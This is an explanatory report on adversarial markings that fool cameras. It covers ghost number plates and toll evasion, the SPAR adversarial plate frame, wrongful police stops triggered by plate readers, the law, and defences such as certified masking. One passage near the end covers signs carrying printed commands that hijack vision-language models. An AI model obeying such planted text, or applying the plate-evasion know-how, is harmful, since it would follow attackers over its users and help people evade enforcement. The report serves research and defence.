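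*Ghosts on the road* (2025), a report by an informal cross-party group of British politicians, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, estimates that as many as one vehicle in fifteen may carry a modified plate that breaks the rules. That upper limit covers all kinds of illegal plate, including some that cameras can read. Britain's police network takes about 90 million readings a day from more than 18,000 cameras.

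Roadside counts are more reliable but cover particular places and drivers. Transport for London checked 1,000 vehicles with cameras designed to spot ghost plates and found illegal plates on 41 per cent of licensed taxis, according to the RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. Taxi drivers pay airport drop-off fees and road charges many times a week, so they have more to gain than most from evading cameras. A later check of about 800 vehicles found 38 per cent. The RAC, a motoring organisation, sees the fall as a sign that enforcement worked, but a three-point difference between samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

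*Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal 'ghost plates' in Birmingham* (Road Safety GB, 2025) reports that police and the camera maker Redspeed detected 4,335 uses of ghost plates by 2,961 vehicles in two weeks. The share of vehicles using ghost plates can't be calculated without the total number that passed the cameras, and Redspeed has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells the equipment. In December 2025 an MP asked the government how well its plate readers detect cloned or ghost plates. The minister's reply, published in *Vehicle Number Plates* (UK Parliament, 2026), described planned changes to the plate standard but gave no detection rate.

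The British inquiry also heard that ghost plates help drug dealers and people smugglers, and that they could let a vehicle pass unrecorded near an airport or a government building. They also put taxi passengers at risk, because police may be unable to trace a taxi in which a passenger was attacked. The published evidence for these harms consists of warnings from officials, with no count of the crimes that went unsolved because of ghost plates.

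### What New York loses

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs toll bridges and tunnels that carried 340 million vehicles in 2025. According to the MTA's *The Policy Brief* (2026), ghost plates have cost it an average of $42 million a year over seven years. The term is broader in New York than in Britain and includes forged plates and fake paper ones.

The estimate is consistent with the number of unbilled crossings. Newsday (2024) obtained MTA records showing about 399,000 crossings a month in early 2024 that the authority could not bill to anyone. At $11.19 each, the price of a major crossing for drivers without a toll tag, these crossings would be worth about $54 million a year. About 155,000 of them a month, worth about $21 million a year, involved covered, blocked or altered plates. The rest involved missing, forged or unreadable plates or other problems.

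The $42 million is under 2 per cent of the $2.5 billion a year in toll income. But in 2024 drivers owed the MTA over $202 million on bills it had posted to them. Much of the missing money is therefore lost after the camera has read the plate correctly.

Mark Levine, then Manhattan's borough president, gave a higher estimate of the city's losses, up to $200 million a year, amNewYork reported. He also said that cameras and toll stations could not process 5 per cent of passing cars. The $200 million includes camera-issued fines as well as tolls, and counts plates unreadable for any reason.

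Enforcement has had less effect than the MTA first suggested. In August 2025, marking the hundredth operation of its task force against these plates, the MTA (2025) announced that unbillable tolls from ghost plates had dropped 20 per cent. Six months later, in a brief asking legislators for stronger penalties, it reported only a slight dip in 2025 after rises from 2022 to 2024. According to Newsday (2025), the number of unbillable crossings of all kinds was almost unchanged in 2024, at 4.98 million, and those with obstructed plates fell by 3.9 per cent. The MTA had a reason to sound successful at the event and worried in the brief, and Newsday's counts are closer to what the brief reported.

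By February 2026 the task force had towed 6,774 vehicles whose owners owed $60.8 million in tolls and fees, or about $9,000 per vehicle.

### A computed frame

In 2025 the American musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan demonstrated a number plate overlay made of computed noise. People can still read the plate through it, but he designed the noise to make plate-reading software fail. Jordan presented it in a video, without controlled trials to show how often it works on police cameras. Officers can also see the overlay, and many laws already forbid covering a plate this way.

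In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) of the University of Texas at Austin describe SPAR, a printed, patterned border that surrounds a license plate without covering any of it. SPAR cost under $100, about half of which went to printing, and commercial AI assistants wrote all the code.

Earlier attacks targeted one stage of the reader, but SPAR targets both. The pattern lowers the detector's confidence that it has found a plate. It also makes the detector draw too large a box, which includes the frame, so the second network tries to read the frame along with the plate. The finished patterns contain shapes that look like a "w", a "3" and an "M". Kalidasu and Ganapathy think these trigger the same parts of the network that recognise real characters.

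They made one frame to prevent a correct reading and another to make the software output a plate number they had chosen. That number differed from the real one in only two characters, which made it much easier to produce than an unrelated number. They tested both frames on fast-alpr, a free plate reader whose code and model parameters anyone can download.

| Test | Fall in correct readings, spoiling frame | Chosen number read, impersonation frame |
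|---|---|---|
| Printed frame, best light | 60.0% | 17.8% |
| Printed frame, all tests | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Frame added to photographs by computer | 72.5% | 15.9% |

The first column gives the fall relative to the reader's accuracy without the frame. If the reader got 80 plates in 100 right without the frame, a fall of 60 per cent would leave it with 32. "Best light" was full sun for the spoiling frame and dusk for the other, so the two headline results came from different conditions.

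Kalidasu and Ganapathy compared their printed frame with a bare plate but not with a proper control, such as a plain or randomly patterned border of the same size. Their computer tests hint at what such a control might show. With the full version of the frame, the plate reader made only 27.5 per cent of its usual number of correct readings. When they left out either of two refinements in the design method, it made roughly twice as many, or about 55 per cent of the usual number, so even a poorly designed frame prevented more than two-fifths of correct readings. An ordinary busy frame may do some of the same damage, which would fit the Institute for Justice's remark that plate holders can throw readers off.

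### Distance, angle and light

To test the frame from above, the researchers flew a small drone up to 3.5 metres high and up to 10 metres from the parked car. They then took phone photographs from points across a car park, from 1.5 to 15 metres away and up to 6 metres to either side. They repeated these photographs in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lamps and at night with the camera's flash.

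Even without a frame, the reader did much worse at long range, while the viewing angle made almost no difference. The frame's effect also depended very little on the angle. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much the frame changed the influence of distance and angle, but in all of them the link with angle is about as weak as chance would produce. To compare different kinds of light, the team had to switch to a larger version of the detector, because the smaller one often missed the bare plate.

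The frame failed at night with the flash, and the spoiling version helped the plate reader. Correct readings rose by 35 per cent and missed plates fell by 44 per cent. A number plate reflects light straight back to its source, so its characters stand out brightly under a flash and the main difficulty is finding the plate. The frame was designed to attract the detector's box, so it led the detector to the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy believe a different way of printing would solve this, but they did not try it.

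This test seems closest to the conditions of a working plate camera, because many of those cameras supply their own light. They also tend to use infrared, in which a printed colour pattern may look quite different or disappear. The researchers left infrared cameras, among other problems, for later work, but ghost plates target them.

The attack was also white-box, and the researchers fitted it to one car, one plate number and one reader. The spoiling pattern lowered the confidence of the smaller detector, on which they had designed it, by 20.5 per cent on average, but lowered that of the larger detector, a bigger version of the same model, by only 14.2 per cent. They did not test the attack on commercial readers, to avoid helping anyone misuse it, and do not claim that it would work on them. The road-sign stickers that worked on laboratory models failed on most real cars, which is a reason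 to expect a lower success rate on commercial readers.

A camera can take several pictures of a passing car. Suppose the plate reader gets 90 per cent of pictures right without the frame and 36 per cent with it. If the camera takes three pictures of a car with the frame and the errors are independent, the reader gets at least one right in 74 per cent of passes. Correlated errors would lower that figure, and the software still has to choose between conflicting readings. But a driver using the frame on a daily commute would be unlikely to avoid every toll.

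Another weakness of the frame is that, unlike a plate cover, it leaves the plate legible, so any clerk or officer who opens the photograph can type in the right number.

### When the camera also records the car

Flock's cameras also log a car's appearance, which the Sherwood Police Department (2026) in Arkansas says helps its officers investigate crimes. If a plate is unreadable, the cameras still record, say, a green Subaru with a roof box and a dented door, and detectives can search for that description at the next camera along the road. That is presumably why the man who wrapped a Toyota for the Def Con conference tried to hide the whole car.

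Police can identify an unusual car from its description alone if it is the only one of its kind to pass a camera that day, as it may well be. But if 40,000 cars pass and one in 200 is a white saloon of the same popular model, police looking for that model have 200 candidates. A description is almost useless to toll authorities, who need the plate number to know whom to bill, so a toll dodger only has to evade the plate reader.

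Police can also check a false number against the vehicle in the photograph. If the recorded number belongs to a blue van and the photograph shows a red hatchback, anyone who compares the two will notice the mismatch. The check fails if the number comes from a similar car.

Vehicle descriptions can also lead police to the wrong person. In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but had no plate number. According to the Institute for Justice, Flock's system matched a different red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away during the attempt. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

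### Stopped for somebody else's plate

On 11 February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the X at the end of an SUV's plate as a Y. The number with the Y was on the hot list as stolen. Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* (2026) describes the stop that followed. An officer ordered the driver out at gunpoint, a second officer did the same to the driver's partner, and they handcuffed both. The couple's six-week-old baby was in the back seat. A dispatcher reported over the radio only after that that the SUV's real plate was not listed as stolen.

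Nobody had tried to fool the camera. In his incident report, which Carscoops obtained, the officer blamed both the reader and the border around the plate. If he was right, an ordinary frame accidentally had the effect that SPAR was designed to produce. His report also mentions a visual check of the plate before the stop, which did not catch the error.

*Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (The Denver Focal, 2026) describes a similar stop in Gunnison, Colorado, on 27 September. A mother was driving two teenagers home when a blurry night picture of her plate led to an alert for a plate that differed by one character. The officer asked his dispatcher about the plate twice and learned both times that it was not on record as stolen, but he still stopped the car with his gun drawn. His department later apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

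In its July 2026 review, the Institute for Justice counted at least 27 wrongful stops and arrests since 2018, and its list has since grown to 36. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers drew and pointed guns before they noticed the mistake. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only cases that reached the press or the courts. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases. In the rest, officers typed a wrong number or misunderstood the system's output.

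Obstructed plates cause some misreadings. In South Carolina, a sheriff's office blamed a tinted plate cover for a misreading that ended with a driver held at gunpoint. Drivers who cover their plates to avoid tolls run the same risk, because a plate reader may misread a half-legible plate as a stolen one.

Most alerts can be wrong even when the camera is fairly accurate, because very few passing cars are stolen. In Roseville, California, Flock sent police 1,427 alerts over two years, and it had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them. Suppose that one passing car in 100,000 is stolen, that the software misreads one plate in 100, and that one misreading in 400 happens to match a number on the hot list. A million cars then produce 10 true alerts and 25 false ones, so 71 per cent of the alerts are wrong.

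Correct readings can also put innocent people in danger if the list is wrong. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general examined two months of alerts in 2025 and found 161 in which the plate matched the list but the car was not stolen. Often nobody had removed the car from the list after its recovery. The 161 in the quoted passage are alerts, not stops, although the headline of 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* suggests that police stopped all 161 drivers. In CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026), a motoring journalist in Minnesota describes how four police cars surrounded him because somebody in California had entered a stolen plate without two of its digits.

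A deliberate false reading could send police after an innocent driver. If a camera records a criminal's car under another person's number, the police may put that number on the hot list, and the next camera its owner passes will alert officers. SPAR is a poor tool for this because it succeeds at most 18 per cent of the time. Criminals can already buy a copy of somebody else's plate, which shows the chosen number to both cameras and police. Britain's 34,455 registered plate suppliers undergo no background checks, and drivers whose plates were copied have faced fines, debt collectors and police investigations. The one advantage of a computed frame over a cloned plate is that an officer who stops the car will find its genuine plate.

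### Florida's ban and the Texas argument

The law usually treats plate markings according to how they affect the plate's legibility, and Florida's is among the most explicit about cameras. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (HB 253, 2025) took effect on 1 October 2025. It bans attaching any "substance, reflective matter, illuminated device, spray, coating, covering, or other material onto or around" a plate if the material interferes with the plate's legibility, its visibility from an angle or the detectability of any feature. It also bans material that "interferes with the ability to record any feature or detail" on the plate. Violations used to be traffic infractions, but the act made knowing violations a crime.

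The act also created offences involving a *license plate obscuring device*. This means a manual, electronic or mechanical device for a vehicle whose purpose is to swap plates, flip a plate out of view, obscure its main details or interfere with recording them. The penalties in the last column come from Florida's general sentencing rules.

| Conduct | Grade | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly attaching material that interferes with a plate | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days in jail, $500 |
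| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days in jail, $500 |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanor | 1 year in jail, $1,000 |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape afterwards | Third-degree felony | 5 years in prison, $5,000 |

Jordan's overlay lies on the plate and would plainly fall under the ban if it works. A frame like SPAR sits "around" the plate, so it is covered too if it interferes in one of the listed ways. A defence lawyer could argue that it doesn't interfere, since the camera still takes a clear picture and only the software gets it wrong. The word "detectability" makes that argument harder, because the frame is meant to make the software less able to detect the plate. The felony charge depends on there being a "device", and it is less clear whether a printed sheet counts as one.

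Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their frame is legal in Texas. The state's Transportation Code forbids a "coating, covering, or protective substance" that affects a plate's visibility, and an attached "sticker, decal, emblem, or other insignia" that makes the plate harder to read. They reason that a border wholly outside the plate is none of these. In *United States v. Granado* a court held that a plate frame is not an insignia. In *United States v. Trevino* and *State of Texas v. Johnson* courts held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text, but the SPAR frame covers none.

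The argument is reasonable, but the clause on coatings and coverings also names "other material" that distorts a plate's detectability, and a prosecutor would probably start there. The defence would reply that the offence concerns what the plate itself has on it, and that the frame is mounted behind it. The rulings that Kalidasu and Ganapathy cite all concern ordinary frames, whose owners were not trying to confuse a computer. No court appears to have ruled on a frame designed to confuse one, in Texas or anywhere else. Even if a Texas court accepted the frame, a driver who used it to avoid a toll would still owe the toll.

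## Defences and what they cost

Makers can try to defend against a marking by changing the model, by altering the picture before the model processes it, or by checking the model's answer afterwards. Each approach reduces accuracy, slows the system or costs money, and somebody has to install it on cameras already in use.

### Training on attacked images

In *adversarial training*, engineers compute a pattern that fools the model in its present state, paste it into pictures that keep their correct labels, and adjust the model until it copes. Then they compute a new pattern against the adjusted model and repeat the process. In symbols, they solve

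$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\max_{p}\ L\big(f_{\theta}(A(x,p,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *A* places pattern *p* in picture *x* under viewing conditions *t*, as in expectation over transformation. The correct answer is *y*, and *L* is a number that grows as the model *f*'s answer gets worse. The inner "max" is the attacker's search for the most damaging pattern, and the outer "min" is the engineers' adjustment of *θ* to counter it.

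The inner search runs again for every batch of training pictures. If it takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times the usual computation. Accuracy on ordinary pictures can also fall, because a network trained this way stops using fragile features that helped it label them.

The model learns to resist only the patterns that the search produces. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well such learning carries over to other patterns. They took three tools that find a pattern in a picture so that software can deal with it, and retrained them on pictures containing 94 patterns. The table averages the tools' results on five kinds of pattern from that collection and on two clothing patterns that the team had left out. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a detector finds people with a tool's help.

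| Tool | Included kinds, before | Included kinds, after | Left-out kinds, before | Left-out kinds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61 | 74 | 19 | 68 |
| Adyolo | 68 | 74 | 13 | 30 |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 86 | 51 | 72 |

Retraining helped in every case, even against the clothing patterns, so a varied collection of examples is worth having. But all three tools still did worse on the new patterns, Adyolo by 44 points. An attacker can choose a pattern that the maker has not collected, so the last column is the better guide to a deliberate attack.

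### Finding and covering the pattern

A cleaning tool looks for a region that differs from normal pictures, blacks it out and passes the rest to the detector. Zheng and colleagues tested nine such tools against hiding attacks on 11 detectors. The detectors scored 31 on average without a tool and 77 with NutNet, the best of the nine. PAD and NAPGuard both reached 76.

NutNet took 71 milliseconds per picture, while PAD took about 30 seconds, which makes PAD too slow for live video. NutNet would still be expensive for a shop with 50 cameras, each recording 30 frames a second. To check all 1,500 pictures a second, the shop would need 107 processors like the one in the test, if each handles one picture at a time. Checking only five frames a second from each camera reduces that to 18, but leaves fewer chances to detect somebody who passes quickly.

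Cleaning tools help least against natural-looking patterns. On two such kinds, SAC changed the detector's score by less than a quarter of a point, and NutNet raised it by 7 and 10 points. These patterns were also weaker, as undefended detectors scored above 70 against them but only 34 to 44 against three noisier kinds. An attacker who uses a natural-looking pattern to get past a cleaning tool therefore gives up much of the attack's effect.

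A tool can also black out the wrong part of an image. When Zheng and colleagues tested the tools on phone photographs of printed patterns, taken from up to nine metres away, PAD did worse than many of the others, despite its strong results in the digital tests. It often mistook people for patterns and removed them, which was the attacker's aim.

A newer idea is to redraw the entire picture with an image generator, to turn any pattern into something harmless. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that this protected detectors better than five earlier tools in tests with pictures of pedestrians. The detectors even did slightly better on clean pictures after redrawing, but probably because the generator and the detectors were trained on the same photo collection. That improvement may not carry over to scenes unlike those photos, such as a dark warehouse yard. The owner would also have to store the original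 video, because a redrawn picture is not evidence of who was there.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing patterns may fail against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed to defeat that particular defence. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) reports that simple attackers with full knowledge of the system easily broke most of the cleaning methods of the time. The best-known count of broken defences comes from work on faint changes to whole images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and a seventh partly.

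Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in newer tools. SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, failed once the attacker made the pattern smoother. PAD held up, as did DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator, but their resistance may not last. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to how hard it is to calculate each pixel's effect on such complicated or random software, and most of the defences that were broken in 2018 had relied on the same difficulty.

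Two other tools, Zmask and Jedi, have a sounder basis for resisting attacks. They look for properties that make patterns work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so a pattern without those properties is less effective. On average, though, they protected detectors less well than NutNet did.

Cleaning each frame separately does not solve the problem for video. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023), two cleaning methods failed to stop an attack on models that recognise actions, and the damage they did to the clean frames made the attack easier.

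### A guarantee from masking twice

A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern below a stated size can change a classifier's answer on certain pictures, whatever the attacker knows. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier.

For example, to protect a picture 224 pixels square against patterns up to 32 pixels square, or 2 per cent of the picture, the software prepares 36 square masks in six rows and six columns. Each mask is 64 pixels wide and starts at most 33 pixels from its neighbour, so they overlap enough that any 32-pixel pattern lies completely under at least one of them.

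The picture is a close-up of a stop sign, with a sticker that makes the classifier answer "speed limit". In the first round, the software makes 36 copies, masks a different part of each and classifies them all. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. Here, 33 copies might give "speed limit" and three "stop". In the second round, the software takes each copy with a minority answer and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all 36 results match that copy's answer, the software returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

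The proof needs one condition, which the tester checks on the clean picture. The classifier must answer correctly under every pair of masks:

$$F(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

Here *F* is the classifier, *x* is the clean picture, *y* is the right answer, and ⊙ means "covered by". If *i* and *j* are equal, the pair is a single mask. The guarantee holds because, once a mask covers the attacker's pattern, the picture is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, whatever the attacker printed.

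- If all 36 first-round answers agree, they are right. One of the masks covers the pattern, so at least one answer must be correct.
- The software never accepts a wrong minority answer. Its mask has left at least part of the pattern showing, but one of the second masks covers the whole pattern and brings back the right answer, so the 36 results cannot all match the wrong one.
- If the right answer is in the minority, the software accepts it. The copy whose mask covers the pattern is now clean, and the condition says that no second mask can change its answer.

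On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of clean pictures correctly, about one percentage point below the undefended classifier. It could guarantee the right answer on 62.1 per cent of pictures against a pattern covering 2 per cent of the image. Many attacks on the remaining pictures would also fail, but without a guarantee.

The method's main drawback is the computation it needs. A clean picture usually takes 36 runs of the classifier instead of one, and a picture with many conflicting answers can take more than a thousand. The method also has trouble with small objects, which faster chips won't fix. If an object fits completely under one mask, covering it changes the answer, so the condition fails. A self-driving car has to react to a distant stop sign, which fills only a small part of the picture, but the method is designed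 to prevent any small region from changing what the car does.

### What guarantees reach in 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser's guarantee is a test result for clean pictures with known labels, but when a camera is in service, it is not known whether a picture already contains a pattern. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once so that the software can issue a guarantee even for a picture that does. The method was tested on 500 ImageNet pictures attacked with 16-pixel patterns, which cover about half a per cent of the picture. Among the pictures that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert gave a guaranteed right answer on 35.1 per cent. PatchCURE, a more recent relative of PatchCleanser, could guarantee none of them.

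PatchCURE was still right more often overall in that test, 67.6 per cent of the time against 62.4, so the guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat. MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. At that speed, certifying every frame from a camera recording 30 frames a second would require more than 70 such processors.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure than PatchCleanser for the same 2 per cent pattern, 75.5 per cent against 62.1, with a single round of masking. Its argument looks weaker than PatchCleanser's two-round proof. The masks overlap so that exactly six cover any pattern, and the software trusts an answer that appears exactly six times. If a seventh masked copy also gives the right answer, the rule no longer picks out that answer, and the software returns the majority answer,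 which the attacker may control. The single round may not save much time either, because by the paper's own formula those settings need 1,176 masks, close to PatchCleanser's worst case.

For detectors, the guarantees are much weaker. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) covers the picture on one side of a line at a time, using 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, and combines the boxes that the detector finds in the uncovered parts. This lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about one point, and the software does not need to know the pattern's size. With a pattern covering 1 per cent of the picture, placed far from the object, the defence could guarantee detection of up to 71 per cent of objects in one collection. With the pattern on the object, as with a printed shirt, the figure was between 12 and 27 per cent, depending on the detector and the pictures. In both cases,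 the guarantee is only that some box will overlap the object.

Newer work has not closed this gap, and buyers still have to choose between a guarantee and a better average result. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends two-round masking to software that lists everything in a picture without locating the objects. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, ObjectSeeker, which offers a guarantee, scored 69 for finding people on YOLO v3 with one pattern in view, against 87 for NutNet, which does not.

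Some certified methods guarantee only a warning when a pattern is present, which is easier than recovering the right answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend such warnings to pictures that the classifier already gets wrong. Warnings suit a staffed control room, but in a driverless car they let anyone with a sticker force the system into its fallback procedure. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that methods of this kind often resort to their fallback.

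There appears to be no certified defence for a surveillance detector running on video, and Lyu and colleagues list video as future work. The closest is *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a defence for robots that turn pictures and a spoken or written instruction into movements. It extends two-round masking from one picture to a robot's whole task. Movements are never exactly equal, so the software accepts one if it stays close enough to the movements computed under every second mask, and every decision in the task has to pass this check.

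Under that rule, a task with 100 decisions would pass only 37 per cent of the time even if each decision passed independently 99 per cent of the time. The team therefore sets the tolerance from complete attack-free runs, so that only a chosen share of them fails. A looser tolerance lets more runs pass but guarantees less about each movement. The certificate means that the robot moved much as it would have with the pattern covered, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes its task. With 36 masks, a single decision could take over 1,300 runs of the model.

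### Checks outside the model

The product can also check the model's answer against other frames, other sensors or common sense. These checks often need no change to the model, and each misses different attacks.

| Check | Helps against | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several frames must agree | False objects that appear briefly | Patterns that work throughout the approach | Slower reactions |
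| A second camera with a different model | Patterns made for one view or one model | Patterns strong enough to fool both | Extra equipment and upkeep |
| Lidar or radar | Hidden vehicles and false distances | False signs, lane lines and printed words | Hardware on every car |
| Stored map | False or missing permanent signs | Roadworks and recent changes | Keeping every road up to date |
| Rules about what is plausible | Absurd readings | Believable false readings | Rejecting rare true readings |

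Requiring a car to detect a sign in more frames before accepting it makes false signs less likely to succeed, but makes it easier to hide real ones. Suppose a car photographs a sign 20 times, an attack that hides a real sign works in 80 per cent of frames, and a false sign is detected in 30 per cent. If the car accepts a sign after three detections and the frames are independent, the hiding attack succeeds 21 per cent of the time and the false sign 96 per cent. If it waits for eight detections, the hiding attack succeeds 97 per cent of the time and the false sign 23 per cent. Similarly, a car that remembers signs after a brief sighting resists hiding attacks but is easy to fool with a false sign.

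Plausibility rules can reduce the harm from false signs without making real ones easier to hide. A car that knows from its map that it is on a motorway can reject a 5 km/h limit. It cannot safely reject 60 km/h, because roadworks often have such limits, so an attacker can still make it slow sharply. A plausibility rule would have worked well in McAfee's test, in which tape turned a 35 mph limit into 85, because only one American road, a toll road in Texas, has a limit that high. It would not have caught a change from 35 to 45.

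Checking an object's size is a similar defence. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports that patterns in the background produced false boxes no bigger than the patterns. Software for a fixed camera can estimate how tall a person should appear at each spot, so it can discard a "person" 40 centimetres high. When the pattern lay on a real object, the false box had a believable size and this check would have failed.

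For cars, the most useful check may be a final calculation of whether the chosen path hits anything. The four driving planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked lack this step. Two of them include learned parts that predict collisions, but they still chose colliding paths in many scenes when the researchers altered the camera's pixels. These predictions rely on the same picture as the rest of the planner, so one disturbance can mislead both. A geometric calculation using lidar or radar positions would avoid this weakness, but the car must have those sensors.

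### Repairing the measurement of distance

Stereo cameras make this error because a repeating pattern lets several shifts fit equally well, and the Florida team's defences address that cause. According to the University of Florida, the team changed the traditional algorithms to recognise a repeating pattern and avoid settling on a false distance. It also modified neural networks to respond differently to such patterns, instead of training them on more striped pictures. The researchers tested the repairs in simulation and on a real vehicle with its sensors, but the university gives no figures for how often they work or how much they slow the software.

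A repair of this kind should work on stripes that nobody has collected, and on fences as well as attacks. It still doesn't determine the true distance when the pictures allow several, but a third camera can. In the earlier example, two cameras allowed distances of 7.5, 10 or 15 metres. If a third camera sits 1.3 times as far from the first as the second does, the first and third cameras allow about 8, 10 or 13.4 metres, and only 10 is on both lists. Every vehicle would need an extra camera and the calibration for it.

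### Separating scene text from instructions

A vision-language model could resist printed commands if it treated writing in a picture as information about the scene and followed instructions only from its developer and user. There is no standard way to enforce that separation. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) suggest filters that look for commands in the picture or for signs of them in the model's answer, further training to resist planted text, and certified masking, but they tested none of these.

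Burbano and colleagues reject two simple defences. The first is to accept instructions only from people the system can identify, which works for a household speaker but not when a stranger holds up a handwritten sign at a crash. The second is to ignore all text, which removes the reason for using a model that can read. They instead want the model to judge whether an instruction makes sense given where the machine is and what it is doing.

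In tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5 ignored the misleading text but also nearly all the helpful text. It looks perfect if judged only by attack success, so a test of any defence has to include real warnings as well as false ones.

Certified masking also has trouble with these signs. They were often larger than the patterns in certified tests, and Lyu and colleagues found that PatchCleanser's guaranteed accuracy fell from 62.1 to 59.0 per cent as the pattern grew from 2 to 3 per cent of the picture. A genuine "Road closed" board is also a small region that changes the answer, and the proof does not distinguish it from an attacker's sign.

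### Updating cameras that are already installed

A maker that retrains a detector has to test it for new false alarms, deliver it to each camera and check that the camera's chip can run it. A camera recording 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, less than half the time NutNet needed. Some older cameras will therefore need new hardware or a connection to a server to use such a tool. Other cameras stay offline or belong to owners who never install updates. Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, and the camera in McAfee's test was already in more than 40 million vehicles.

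The attacker's work is quicker. Bouzidi and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on one mid-range graphics card to compute a patch against a planner whose workings they knew. Printing the patch and making it work outdoors would take longer, and most attackers do not have the model. But a pattern that works on one version of a camera stays useful until every camera of that version has been changed.

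Frequent updates have a side benefit, since any substantial change to a model may spoil the patterns made for the old version. Using different models at one site helps for the same reason, but the owner then has to buy from several suppliers and maintain several systems.

### Who pays

A shop that loses stock when its cameras miss a thief has a reason to pay for better ones, and a toll authority has a reason to pay for cameras that detect ghost plates. The incentive is much weaker when a mistake harms somebody else. If a police force buys a cheap plate reader that confuses an X with a Y, the police may detain an innocent driver. A car that brakes for a false sign endangers the driver behind it, and a car that misses a real sign at a junction endangers pedestrians, but these people did not choose the car.

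The design choices above therefore determine who bears the risk. Letting a car accept a sign after three detections protects people at junctions but puts the traffic behind at greater risk, and requiring eight does the opposite. Car buyers are unlikely to know which setting they have, and people outside the car cannot choose it. Adding a final collision check or a third camera raises the price for customers, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

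Some of the protection outsiders need is cheap, though. In Gunnison, requiring officers to act on the dispatcher's check of the plate would have prevented the stop at gunpoint. This would have taken a few seconds and no new equipment.

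## How the risk has been judged

A marking's success rate alone is a poor measure of risk, because two markings may fool a model equally often but differ in who would use them and what harm they would do. A taxi driver who hides a number plate from cameras saves money several times a week and seldom hurts anyone. Hiding a stop sign gains a person nothing unless they want a crash, and they can't choose who will be in it.

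A threat assessment has to establish who would gain from fooling the camera, what they would need to know, and how much time and money the attack would take. It also has to consider whether an easier method would work as well, how bad the result could be, and whether anybody would notice the marking before it did harm. No published assessment covers all of these questions. Computer scientists have written mostly about easier methods and the time and money needed, official bodies have written mostly about possible harm, and hardly anyone has evidence about motives.

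### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the best-known sceptical argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to found the field. They thought somebody who wanted cars to miss a stop sign would not choose a computed pattern over a method that needs no machine learning. A subtle pattern takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the car that happens to pass. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise, and it works on every model, from every angle and in any light, because there is nothing left to detect. Covering the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign is also easier than computing a pattern.

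Self-driving cars already have to cope with signs blown down by the wind, signs missing from junctions, and pedestrians with road signs on their T-shirts. A manufacturer whose cars handle these cases safely has dealt with much of the danger from stickers too. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a car would be better off with a sign reader that resists faint changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

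Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised research on defences against faint changes to a picture. More than fifty papers on such defences assumed that the attacker starts from a given picture and may alter it only slightly, but the group could not find a real product whose attackers would face that limit. Most patterns on signs and clothes are conspicuous, so this part of the criticism does not apply to them.

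One attack that Gilmer and colleagues found convincing involves a group of people banned from a building where cameras compare faces with a watchlist and guards check that nobody covers their face. Any member of the group may try to get in, with any disguise that looks like a real face. An obvious mask would alert the guards, so a disguise that fools only the software is useful. If the intruder instead has to pass for a particular employee, the researchers thought a good prosthetic mask would work better than patterned glasses, because it might fool the guard as well.

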